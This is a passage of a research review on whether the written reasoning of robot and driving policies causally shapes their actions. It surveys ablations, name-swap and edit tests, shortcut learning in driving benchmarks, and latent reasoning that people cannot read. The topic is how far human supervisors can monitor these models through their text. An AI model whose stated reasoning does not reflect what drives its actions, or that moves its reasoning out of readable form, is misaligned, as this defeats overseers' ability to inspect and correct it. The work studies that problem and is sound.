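If much of the gain comes from training, a higher success rate is not evidence that the text explains the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA to output the action first and the reasoning afterwards, so the reasoning could not affect the action it followed. This policy still succeeded 69.2% of the time on LIBERO-90, compared with 67.1% for a policy that reasoned first and 62.0% for one with no reasoning. The 62.0% figure comes from earlier work by other researchers, so the size of the gain over no reasoning is less certain than the ranking of the two reasoning policies.

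The opposite inference also fails, because a policy that performs well without text may still depend on text when it has written some. A network trained with reasoning dropout can run either way. If it starts at the action, only the image and the instruction determine the motion. If it writes first, the action step can also attend to a plan and a list of coordinates. The two modes may have the same success rate and still reach their actions differently. A supervisor who turns the text on for inspection is inspecting a different process from the one that runs when the text is off.

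Robots can also learn to rely on written reasoning. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, challenge the view that reasoning is mainly useful in training. For tasks that involved arranging eight blocks into patterns, they trained a vision-language model to write freely about the scene and then give a short instruction, which a separate fixed policy carried out. The model was trained first on reasoning from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded instructions matching an expert's.

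When Wu and colleagues stopped the trained model from writing its reasoning, its success rate at making a V shape fell from 69.2% to 20.3%. The rate was 26.6% when reasoning was limited to 50 tokens and 59.4% when it was limited to 100. Across the nine tasks used in training, the average success rate fell from 49.7% to 30.2% without reasoning.

This shows that the trained model relied on its text, but it overstates how much a robot needs text for these tasks. Reinforcement learning had penalised very short responses, so the model had rarely skipped its reasoning during training. A model trained by plain imitation to give instructions without reasoning averaged 45.2% on the same nine tasks, well above the reasoning model without its text. On five tasks that neither model had trained on, removing the text lowered the reasoning model's average by only about four points, from 39.9% to 35.6%.

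Imitation models that trained on reasoning but did not write it out averaged about 34% on those five tasks. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that training on reasoning can't replace writing it. However, their model was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the imitation models were not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing the reasoning.

The text may matter more here because it serves as memory. The model receives its previous response at each step, so it can carry forward a plan or a note about a failed move that the current image does not show. The stronger model that supplied the reasoning also improved with this history, from 44.9% to 51.0% at arranging blocks in a line.

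A smaller experiment also favours reasoning at run time. *ICLR* (2026), a study of robots that learn a new task from examples in their input, trained a policy with reasoning dropout and gave it ten attempts at putting a toy hedgehog in a box. The policy did worst when it skipped its visual reasoning entirely, but reasoning at every eighth step worked as well as at every step.

### Which parts of the text help

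*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, tests the written fields one at a time on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions. The table shows how each field changed the success rate, in percentage points. The baseline without reasoning was 19.0% for models trained only on the benchmark and 25.2% for models first trained on Bridge.

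| Field in the training text | Benchmark only | Bridge first | Bridge first, with reasoning dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reason | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
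| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The fields that most resemble an explanation (the goal, plan, subtask and reason) did not help on their own. The two fields that did help were descriptions of the action itself, one as a phrase such as "move left" and the other as a path across the image. A supervisor could learn from these what the arm is about to do, but not why. Reasons helped only in combination, and movement and reason together added 5.2 points.

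The large losses for gripper positions and object boxes came instead from inconsistent labels. On the benchmark, the simulator supplied nearly exact coordinates. For Bridge, other models estimated them, and the estimates changed erratically between almost identical frames. A network trained on such labels has to give different answers to nearly the same image, which the researchers call "CoT contamination". Reasoning dropout removed most of the damage, apparently because less of the network's training used the bad labels.

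More reasoning data did not fix this. For a policy that wrote its reasoning before its actions, pre-training on Bridge changed scores by about a point at most, and pre-training on four datasets together lowered every score by 1.6 to 3.6 points. The researchers think errors in the written text spread to the actions that follow it, which would mean the text did influence the actions but made them worse.

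Their own model, ERVLA, trains on reasoning but runs without it. It scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts. When the researchers removed the reasoning from training, the score fell about 16 points, to 70.8%. Reasoning was not sufficient by itself, since a version that kept it but lacked an extra training task, in which the language model predicts and scores candidate actions, reached only 61.9%. The researchers conclude that embodied reasoning is best treated as a training signal that reshapes the model's representations, which would make readable output at run time optional.

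### Reasoning that nobody can read

Other developers keep an intermediate reasoning step but no longer put it into words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a policy that turns its written reasoning into continuous internal states, so it can reason before acting without the delay of generating text. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) drops the reasoning step entirely at run time. Both methods aim to keep the performance gain from reasoning, but they no longer produce sentences that a person could read.

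Wu, Matsushima and Ota argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) that language is the wrong medium for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many separate movements, so it offers little guidance about the next one, and words describe exact shapes and forces poorly. Their policy instead produces up to two "thoughts" before each sequence of 16 actions. Each thought is a list of numbers that the model never translates into text.

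On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of the LIBERO tasks, this policy averaged 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, the strong VLA it builds on. The gains were largest when objects had moved or the goal had changed. Removing the thoughts reduced success in both cases, so they appear to help the policy perform the tasks.

The researchers want these thoughts to be "shareable" and "verifiable", as language is, but they use both words more narrowly. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model has to decode the thoughts and use them to predict the correct actions. This checks that another model can use the thoughts, but a human supervisor needs to know what they mean. People can inspect them only indirectly, through plots that compress the numbers into a few dimensions. In one test, a robot sorting clothes waited for a pair of green socks while someone threw other objects into view.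 The plotted point stayed in one region until the socks arrived and then jumped to another, so an observer could see that the robot's internal state had changed. But if the robot had mistaken a green towel for the socks, the plot would not have shown what the error was, whereas the written label did in the hammer example.

Some developers still prefer to keep the text. *Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that writes a subgoal, generates an image of the desired next scene, writes how to reach it and then acts. Removing the text that follows the image reduced average success on five real-world tasks from 85% to 70%. Success fell most on long tasks, such as making breakfast, and did not change for hanging up a cup. People can inspect every intermediate step, but the experiments measure only how often the robot succeeds.

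A model may also ignore reasoning that people cannot read. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, studied vision-language models that generate internal "imagination" tokens before answering questions about images. Replacing these tokens with uninformative ones left accuracy unchanged. One cause was that the ideal tokens used in training added little to the original image, so the models learned to bypass them. A robot's written reasoning can be redundant in the same way, since the camera image is usually still available when the policy chooses its action. With text, however, a researcher can change "left" to "right" and know which way the arm should move if the policy follows the words.

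## Editing a robot's reasoning to see whether its actions change

The simplest edit test on a robot is a correction, in which a person tells it where its reasoning has gone wrong.

### Corrections from an operator

Zawalski and colleagues tested such edits on three of their hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up any object that was not yellow. Their reasoning policy had succeeded only 32% of the time. In new trials, an operator could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten text for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%.

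Two policies that write no reasoning, OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, also received one remark per attempt. ChatGPT worked each remark into the policy's instructions, but neither policy improved as much.

This is good evidence that people can steer the policy through its text, but it is a loosely controlled test of cause and effect. The operator watched the attempt go wrong, chose when to step in, and supplied facts that the policy had missed. The operator never made a useless or false remark for comparison. The rewritten text also tended to end by naming a movement. In one example the researchers gave ChatGPT, the remark "close" became a few lines of reasoning that ended in "Close gripper". The policy had seen phrases like this paired with the matching motion throughout training, so it could have followed the final phrase and ignored the plan and reasons before it.

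### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh, Ansari and colleagues ran a tighter test in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using a policy called DeepThinkVLA. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, trained this policy to imitate demonstrations with generated reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for finishing tasks. Every ten simulation steps, the policy writes a short description of the scene and its next goal, then outputs ten actions at once. The action step can attend to the image, the instruction and the new text.

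The test replaces every object name in a text with another from a fixed list and changes nothing else. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The same swap can also alter the policy's own rationale, which for this task ends with "Turn the knob on the stove".

Trinh and colleagues compared four combinations of instruction and rationale on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO simulated benchmarks, with 600 attempts for each combination.

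| Instruction | Rationale | Success at "turn on the stove" | Success over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The policy's own | 100% | 97.3% |
| Intact | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the policy from the intact instruction | 90.0% | 59.3% |

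To get the correct rationale for the last combination, the researchers gave the policy the original instruction and the current image, and saved what it wrote. They then inserted this text when the policy acted under the altered instruction. They repeated this each time the policy was due to write a rationale.

### Why the recovery shows dependence

With the altered instruction, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 11.5% of the time when it wrote its own rationale and 59.3% when it received the correct one. The instruction's wording and the starting positions were identical in both cases. A policy that chose its actions from the image and the instruction alone, like the car that drives by its camera in the junction example, would have done equally badly both times. The 47.8-point gain therefore shows that DeepThinkVLA's actions depend on the content of its rationale.

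The robot could not have inferred the correct goal from the image either, because all ten tasks take place in the same scene. Once the instruction named the wrong object, only the inserted text named the right one.

All ten tasks improved, with gains ranging from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for turning on the stove. If the rationale made no difference, all ten would improve about once in 1,000 tries. The researchers pre-registered the comparison, fixing the analysis before they ran the decisive condition.

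Swapping names only in the rationale lowered performance by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was still correct. This also suggests that the policy's actions depend on the rationale, but the researchers had seen an earlier version of this result before they fixed their plan, so they report it as an observation. Some of the drop could come from the insertion itself. When they reinserted the policy's own unaltered text at one moment in a task, the action barely changed, but they did not repeat this over whole attempts. Any drop caused by insertion would make the recovery look smaller, so it can't explain the 47.8 points.

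### What the correct text did not restore

Even with the correct rationale, the policy's success rate was 38 points below the 97.3% it achieved when both the instruction and the rationale were intact. Trinh and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the rationale, not the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on, and had therefore predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points. They had also decided in advance that a shortfall as large as the drop caused by altering only the rationale would count against the hypothesis. The actual shortfall was well above that threshold, and they report the prediction as falsified.

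The rationale does not fully determine the robot's actions, because the instruction also reaches the action step directly. A wrong instruction can make the arm depart from what a correct rationale describes. The policy did better with a correct instruction and a wrong rationale (76.5%) than with a wrong instruction and a correct rationale (59.3%). This suggests that the instruction matters more, but ten tasks were too few to test the difference properly.

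The 38-point loss also doesn't measure the instruction's share of the influence on the robot's actions, because some of the loss may come from confusion between two contradictory texts in the same input. The researchers suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms, which would disturb it without contradicting the rationale.

When the task was to put the wine bottle on the rack, the policy failed in 90% of attempts, even though it received a correct rationale every time it was due to write one. With both texts intact, it failed in about 8%. Someone supervising the robot by reading only its rationale would have had little reason to expect the higher failure rate.

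### Where only language fixes the goal

In an earlier set of runs, the researchers had swapped names in the rationale on all four LIBERO suites, with the instruction intact. They had also swapped names in the instruction and let the policy write its rationale from that. The table gives the points of success lost in each case. (The rationale swap cost 19.3 points on Goal here and 20.8 in the later runs, which used a rebuilt software environment.)

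| Suite | Set-up | What the words must supply | Rationale swapped | Instruction swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scene, ten different goals | The goal itself | 19.3 | 85.2 |
| Spatial | Two identical bowls, one of which goes on a plate | Which bowl | 6.2 | 36.0 |
| Long | Nine scenes for ten tasks, mostly with several parts | Very little | 4.7 | 32.5 |
| Object | Ten scenes, with one object to put in a basket | Which object | 3.2 | 22.3 |

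Trinh and colleagues explain that the rationale matters most where only language specifies the goal. On the Goal suite, the camera shows the same stove, bowl and bottle for every task. On the Long suite, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each. When the scene is the kitchen with two moka pots, a policy can learn to put both on the stove regardless of the text.

The suites rank in the same order by how much performance drops when the instruction is altered. This supports the explanation, because the drop roughly measures how much the policy relies on language in each suite. The explanation may also hold for the Object suite, even though the instructions there have to pick out one object. Each of its tasks has its own scene, so the policy may have learned to recognise those tasks by sight as well.

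The only evidence so far is one large gap between Goal and the other three suites. The researchers had planned to check the idea across all 40 tasks, using the number of similar objects in each scene. They dropped the analysis before computing any result because that number did not vary within three of the suites.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes transplanting the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another where the agent had chosen a different action. The agent then gave the action from the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 60–67%, against 13–17% for its original action. Changes to the text had less influence when the agent already strongly preferred an action. A robot that recognises its task from the scene may similarly have largely settled its choice before it reads its own text.

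### Object names and little else

The researchers also altered DeepThinkVLA's rationales in other ways, again with the instruction intact:

- Putting the sentences in a random order changed success by at most about 2 points on any suite.
- Reversing direction words, such as left and right, changed it by at most 2.5 points.
- Padding with filler text changed it by at most about 2 points.
- A plausible but wrong rationale, written by another language model, lowered the average by 0.5 points.
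- Replacing words or parts of words at random did little on most suites. On Goal, however, success fell from 96.7% to 92.3% when half the text was random, and to 80.2% when all of it was.

Swapping object names lowered the average by 8.3 points, more than any of these other edits. Trinh and colleagues think random replacement hurt performance on the Goal suite because it eventually destroyed the object names. The plausible but wrong rationale probably did little damage because it still named objects in the scene.

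The actions therefore seem to depend on a small part of the text. The text may give locations, an order of events and a reason for the next step, but the action step mostly uses it to identify which object to deal with, which the instruction usually specifies already. The object's name does causally affect the actions, but this doesn't show that the policy follows the argument in which the name appears.

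The result for direction words is less surprising because, in DeepThinkVLA's text, these words mostly give an object's location, which the camera also shows. In the text that Zawalski and colleagues used, direction words often name the next movement, so reversing them might have a much larger effect. Success rates also don't measure how the arm moves, so shuffled sentences could change its path without changing the result.

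### A second test of the same policy

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text and found almost no effect on success. They left the instruction unchanged and ran 100 attempts per condition on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus.

| Text given to the action step | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
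| Claims about objects altered | 87% |
| Claims about the next action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits did change the gripper command, which differed from the original run in 19–27% of the edited action sequences. But the changes did not follow the meaning of the words, since reversing the stated action altered the command slightly less often than gibberish did.

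Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the policy's text. When the text mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved in the stated direction within the next ten steps only 9.0% of the time. They moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%. The 9.0% figure probably understates how well the text matches the movements, because the researchers identified intentions by searching for keywords. A policy that writes about grasping a bowl while the arm is still on its way to it would count as not following its text. This problem is less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction.

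The mix of tasks may account for much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about object names. In Karnik and colleagues' larger evaluation, only about a quarter of the attempts were Goal tasks. If their 100 attempts had a similar mix, the expected average loss from the name swap would be about 8 points. Their confidence interval for altered object claims extends only to a loss of 5 points, so a small gap remains, perhaps because the two groups altered the names differently.

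Karnik and colleagues never altered the instruction. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect only when the instruction was wrong and the rationale was the sole source of the right goal. The policy Karnik and colleagues tested may have relied little on the rationale because it had a correct instruction. A test that edits only the rationale can miss a dependence on it that appears when another source of the same information fails.

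### Text unlike anything in training

Yin and colleagues ran a simpler test on their own policy. Its average success rate across the four suites was 96.8% with its reasoning, 96.5% with the reasoning removed, and 85.1% with random text in its place. On the Goal suite, random text reduced success to 60.2%. The policy did not need the reasoning for these tasks, but the wrong text could still make it fail.

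These figures also bear on whether imitation alone can make actions depend on text. Yin and colleagues argue that it can't, and that reinforcement learning creates the dependence. When they changed how the simulated arm's joints could move, the version trained only by imitation lost 32.0 points, about as much as a policy that writes no reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the loss was 24.4 points, or 27.7 with the reasoning hidden. But the scores in the random-text test match those of the policy before reinforcement learning, so the imitation-trained version was apparently already sensitive to its text.

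A smaller policy depends much more on its written reasoning after imitation alone. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the policy to write a plan at the start of each task and a short status report before every eight actions. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered success by 40 to 45 points. However, a policy trained without any plans did only 1.3 points worse on the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-Plus, so the full policy had learned to rely on plans when it could have learned to do almost as well without them.

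An empty plan did roughly as much damage as a contradictory one, which is odd because an empty plan contains no wrong information. The policy always had a plan during training, so its failure without one may partly reflect an unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the plan's content.

Every edit test has some version of this problem, because imitation training doesn't determine what a policy does when its text and the scene conflict. The policy might fall back on the image and the instruction, making the text look less important than it normally is, or it might behave erratically, making the text look more important.

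Five recorded attempts at turning on the stove hint at the first possibility. In each, Trinh and colleagues replaced the stove with another object in the rationale without changing the instruction. The policy still turned on the stove when the rationale named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. It failed both times the rationale named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, because the arm went for the cream cheese. Most objects on the swap list are absent from the Goal scene, so if the pattern holds, the average drop of 20.8 points understates how strongly naming a wrong object that is present can steer the arm. Five attempts are too few to establish this, and the success rates don't help because they count going for the wrong object and fumbling the right one equally as failures.

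The name-swap test's figures also come from one policy, which the researchers chose because its text is easy to replace, and from ten tasks in a simulator. With so few tasks, their statistical test could detect only large effects. Yin and colleagues have used their method on a physical two-armed robot, where it succeeded in 45% of attempts at three tasks. They trained that version by imitation alone because reinforcement learning would have required too many unsafe trials. The physical robot's policy may therefore not use its text the way the simulated policy does.

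## Driving models trained with and without reasoning

DeepThinkVLA's actions depended most on its text when it could learn the goal only from language. Driving models usually have other information to use. A car's recent motion predicts fairly well where it will be in three seconds, so a model can closely match a human driver without using its reasoning, or even its cameras. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to test whether such models' written reasoning causes their plans.

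### Separating the inputs

The DriveMind dataset contains about 50,000 moments from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving. For each moment, a model receives images from eight cameras and a short text giving the car's current velocity, its motion over the past three seconds, and a point on the route ahead. Song and colleagues call this text the "priors". The model learns to write a rationale and then the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds. Because the images, priors and rationale are separate blocks, the researchers could remove any of them and retrain the model.

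To make the rationales, software first extracted the lanes, traffic lights and nearby objects from nuPlan's annotations. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then commented on each, for example on whether a pedestrian posed a threat. Before writing the driving decision, it also received the path that the human driver went on to take. Its prompt included instructions to sound predictive and not to report the future data. Human reviewers rejected only two of about 5,000 samples, but they were judging whether the text fitted the scene and the path, which GPT-4.1 already had, so their approval shows that the rationales are plausible.

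*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) attributes weak links between reasoning and planning to labels like these, which describe a motion but are not derived from whatever determined it. Such labels may contribute to the problem, but the junction example showed that better labels would not be enough to fix it.

### Driving without cameras

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, on several versions of the data and tested each resulting model on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios. The open-loop score compares the model's planned path with the human driver's, without letting the model control the car. The table gives results for three-second plans.

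| Training data | Open-loop score (out of 100) | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and rationale | 92.56 | 0.33 m |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 0.33 m |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 0.32 m |
| Images and rationale, with priors that omit past motion | 82.82 | 0.78 m |
| Images and rationale, with priors that omit past and current motion | 57.70 | 2.04 m |
| Images and rationale | 54.56 | 2.26 m |

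Adding the rationale made almost no difference. The open-loop score might not show a small benefit because its error limits are loose (it allows an average error of up to eight metres, for example), but the displacement error shows no benefit either. A second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern, scoring 92.22 with everything and 93.03 with the priors alone.

A model without images can score this well because the priors record the reactions of a driver who could see the road. When a driver notices a red light and brakes, the recorded velocities start to fall, and the model only has to continue the trend. Similarly, a car that has already slowed for a pedestrian will often still be slow three seconds later. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 90.81, against 90.14 for the model with images and reasoning.

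The short horizon also helps. Suppose a driver travelling at a steady speed begins to brake at 1 m/s², with no warning in the motion history. After three seconds, a model that predicts constant speed will be wrong by ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 metres. The benchmark would not count this as a miss, because it counts only plans that stray more than six metres from the human's path.

Song and colleagues also let the models control the car in simulation. The models scored 92.38 with everything and 92.54 with the priors alone. None of the score's eight components measures whether the car stopped at a red light.

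The researchers interpret the collapse without priors as evidence that the models had learned a shortcut. They are probably partly right, but the images show only a single moment, so a model without priors cannot tell how fast the car is moving. A person looking at the same images would also have trouble. The model without priors scored 94.47 when the car was stationary in traffic but only 27.48 during lane changes.

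The study also lacks a model trained on images alone, with neither rationales nor priors, which would be the most revealing comparison for capability. If that model scored well below 54.56, the rationales would be helping once the shortcut was gone. The closest available result comes from OmniDrive, a driving model that the researchers trained on separate questions about the scene instead of a rationale leading to the plan. It scored 57.32 without priors, so the rationale may not have been essential, though OmniDrive differs in other ways too.

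### When the rationale and the motion history disagree

Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for relying on ablations, but Song and colleagues' revised paper adds an edit test. The researchers replaced the driving decision in the model's rationale with an incompatible one from another scenario, left the images unchanged, and let the model produce its plan. The score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene also had little effect, giving a score of 92.36.

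Following a wrong decision, such as stopping instead of driving on, would often take the car well outside the benchmark's limits. The model therefore seems to have largely ignored the replacement. But the edit left the rest of the rationale in place, so the descriptions of lanes and vehicles could still have had some influence.

Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways component of the motion history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but kept the images and current velocity the same. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, while the rationale still fitted the images and supported the original direction. The rationale contradicted the plan in every sample the researchers inspected, although they do not report how many there were. This model resembles car B in the junction example, except that it relies on its past motion instead of its camera.

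A smaller change, adding a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed, had a similar effect. It moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the added velocity alone would carry the car. One possible reason is that sideways velocity usually accompanies a turn in the training data, so the model planned a turn.

They had already given this model extra training with reinforcement learning, hoping to strengthen the link between reasoning and planning. It didn't help, and the open-loop score fell slightly, from 92.56 to 92.25. But 90% of the reward was for accurate positions and velocities and the rest was for using the required format, so a model could earn the full reward while ignoring the content of its rationale. In a later attempt, the researchers also rewarded rationales for mentioning relevant traffic lights, signs and road users. The same sideways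 velocity still moved the plan by 5.77 metres. Neither reward required the plan to follow the text, so these experiments don't rule out using reinforcement learning to create such a link.

The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each step of a Transformer's computation. As the model wrote its plan, the share of attention on the priors rose from 11.5% in the early layers to 27.0% in the final layer, while the share on the images stayed below 3%. These shares fit the other results, but the rationale received 19.4% in the final layer and more than the priors did in the early and middle layers.

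Attention weights cannot show which input caused the plan. A heavily weighted token may carry little relevant information, or later layers may discard what it contributes. The rationale's tokens have also already drawn on the images and priors, so attention to the rationale can pass along information from those inputs. Song and colleagues describe high attention to the rationale as evidence of a correlational link. The tests that edit the decision and mirror the history are better evidence because they change an input and measure the effect on the plan.

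From these results, the researchers propose the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, which holds that the plan relies mainly on the priors and largely ignores the images and the rationale, and that the rationale is a by-product of training. They have good evidence for this in the models they trained on DriveMind, where the rationales neither improved planning nor faithfully explained it. But they also call the disconnect between reasoning and planning fundamental to the way developers currently train driving models. That broader claim is harder to support from this benchmark, because a model without images can match one with them.

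### The shortcut in other driving benchmarks

Driving models exploited the car's own motion even before they wrote rationales. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied nuScenes, a widely used dataset in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. They trained a small network on only the car's velocity, acceleration, rotation and driving command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a much more complex planner that also used cameras.

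They then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect any objects, but its planning error rose only to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and set the input speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) also found that VAD's error rose by more than 800% when the input speed was zero, and that the planner did much worse on turns than on straight roads.

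Different measures can expose the shortcut. Li and colleagues counted how often planned paths hit the edge of the road. The small network had a lower average error than UniAD, another camera-based planner, but its paths hit the edge 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for UniAD.

Easy scenes do not fully explain the DriveMind result. Song and colleagues limited simple situations to 26.9% of their training data. On the hard test scenarios, such as turns and lane changes, the blind model still scored 91.53, against 91.31 for the model with images and reasoning. The human driver's recorded motion and the short horizon probably explain more of the result than the number of straight roads does.

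On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving, the shortcut is much less effective. *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) lists a score of 20.6 for continuing at constant velocity and 65.6 for a small network that sees only the car's own motion. The camera-based planners in its comparison score at least 83.4. NAVSIM is therefore a better benchmark for testing whether reasoning helps.

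### Where rationales improved planning

Luo and colleagues trained one driving model to reason before planning and another to plan directly. After imitation learning, the reasoning model performed better, scoring 86.2 to the other's 83.3. Reasoning lowered performance in the simplest scenes and raised it in more complex ones, where the car was near a road boundary or another object might affect its path.

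After reinforcement learning, the model with reasoning scored 88.9 and the model without it scored 88.3. A third model, which learned to choose when to reason, scored 90.3. In one simple scene, the model that always reasoned treated an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away as critical, wrote that the car should change to the right lane, and planned a path that left the drivable area. The plan matched the text, but one example cannot show that the text caused the error.

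Some of the apparent advantage of reasoning may come from how developers train models that don't reason. *NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a model without rationales on 80,000 NAVSIM samples. The model scored 76.66, more than 12 points behind models that reason, and standard reinforcement learning raised that only to 77.18. The algorithm gave too little weight to scenes in which the model's attempts varied widely in quality. A version that corrected this raised the score to 85.62. Better training therefore closed most of the original gap without rationales, although the model still trails the best reasoning systems.

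The cleanest evidence for a benefit comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA. Its rationales connect each driving decision to causes visible in the moments before it. NVIDIA fine-tuned the same base model in three ways on the same driving clips and measured the error of its six-second paths, counting only the best of six attempts at each scene.

| Trained to produce | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
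|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Short description of the manoeuvre, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Full rationale, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

The full rationale reduced planning error by about 5% on ordinary scenes and 13% on hard ones. On hard scenes, describing the manoeuvre produced about half of the gain, and the rest of the rationale produced the remainder. Similarly, descriptions of movement helped robot arms more than stated reasons did.

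NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long. The model trained with reasoning left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the model trained without it. Close encounters with other road users occurred in 3% and 4% of scenarios respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. These results contradict any general claim that rationales cannot improve driving, but they do not show whether the model needs to write them while it drives.

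Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested that on two later Alpamayo models. They used rare situations such as accidents, road closures and construction zones, and scored plans from 0 to 10. Hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that produces the path changed the score from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. Both models still did better than the best planner without reasoning, which scored 3.52, but they differ from it in much more than their use of rationales.

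The two studies suggest that the rationales helped mainly during training, as they did for many robot policies. This is not certain, because the studies tested different versions of the model on different scenes. The reasoning also may not need to be in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reports more accurate paths from a model that reasons in internal tokens.

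If training on rationales works by teaching a model which objects matter, models that understand a scene better should also plan better. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about what causes a car's behaviour with the paths they planned when the scene hypothetically changed, for instance when a green light turned red. They found no statistically significant correlation between the two across models, but they tested only 13 models and could have missed a moderate relationship.

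## Driving models whose stated reasons were changed

Song and colleagues based their decoupling hypothesis on models they had trained themselves. Manalu and colleagues instead tested four driving models released by other developers (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5), without changing their weights. They edited the text each model had written about a scene, had the model plan its path again, and measured how far the path moved.

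### How the text reaches the path

AutoVLA's vocabulary includes tokens that stand for short movements of the car. The model writes its reasoning first and then outputs a series of these tokens as its plan, so each movement token can depend directly on the words before it.

ORION answers three questions: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. It then processes its answers together with the camera images and condenses the result into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. A separate network generates the path from this token, without receiving the text of the answers.

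The two Alpamayo models each write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several passes. On each pass, it attends to the internal states that the language model stored while processing the images and writing the sentence. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) points out that there is no separate interface between reasoning and action. The action expert receives the image and text states together, so it can use either or both.

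Some driving models do not pass their written reasoning to the planner. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive for this reason, since editing its text could not change the path.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

Two of the edits take the content away, and the other three change the decision:

- *Deletion* removes the text. "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" becomes an empty string.
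- *Filler* substitutes meaningless tokens of the same length. "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" becomes a column of full stops.
- *Rewriting* has a language model change the decision. "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side".
- *Negation* reverses the decision with a fixed template. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed.
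- *Swapping* inserts a decision from another scene. "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" becomes "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle".

To remove the reaction to new wording, Manalu and colleagues subtracted each model's response to a paraphrase of its own text in the same scene:

effect of an edit = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrased path, original path)

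Here D is the displacement error between two paths from the same model, so it measures how far the path moved, not how good it was. If a rewritten decision moved a path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect would be 0.6 metres. The effect is negative when the paraphrase moves the path further than the rewritten decision does.

For comparison, the researchers also blanked each model's cameras and measured the response. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres. Rewriting the decision had an effect of 0.639 metres, which is 19.5% as large.

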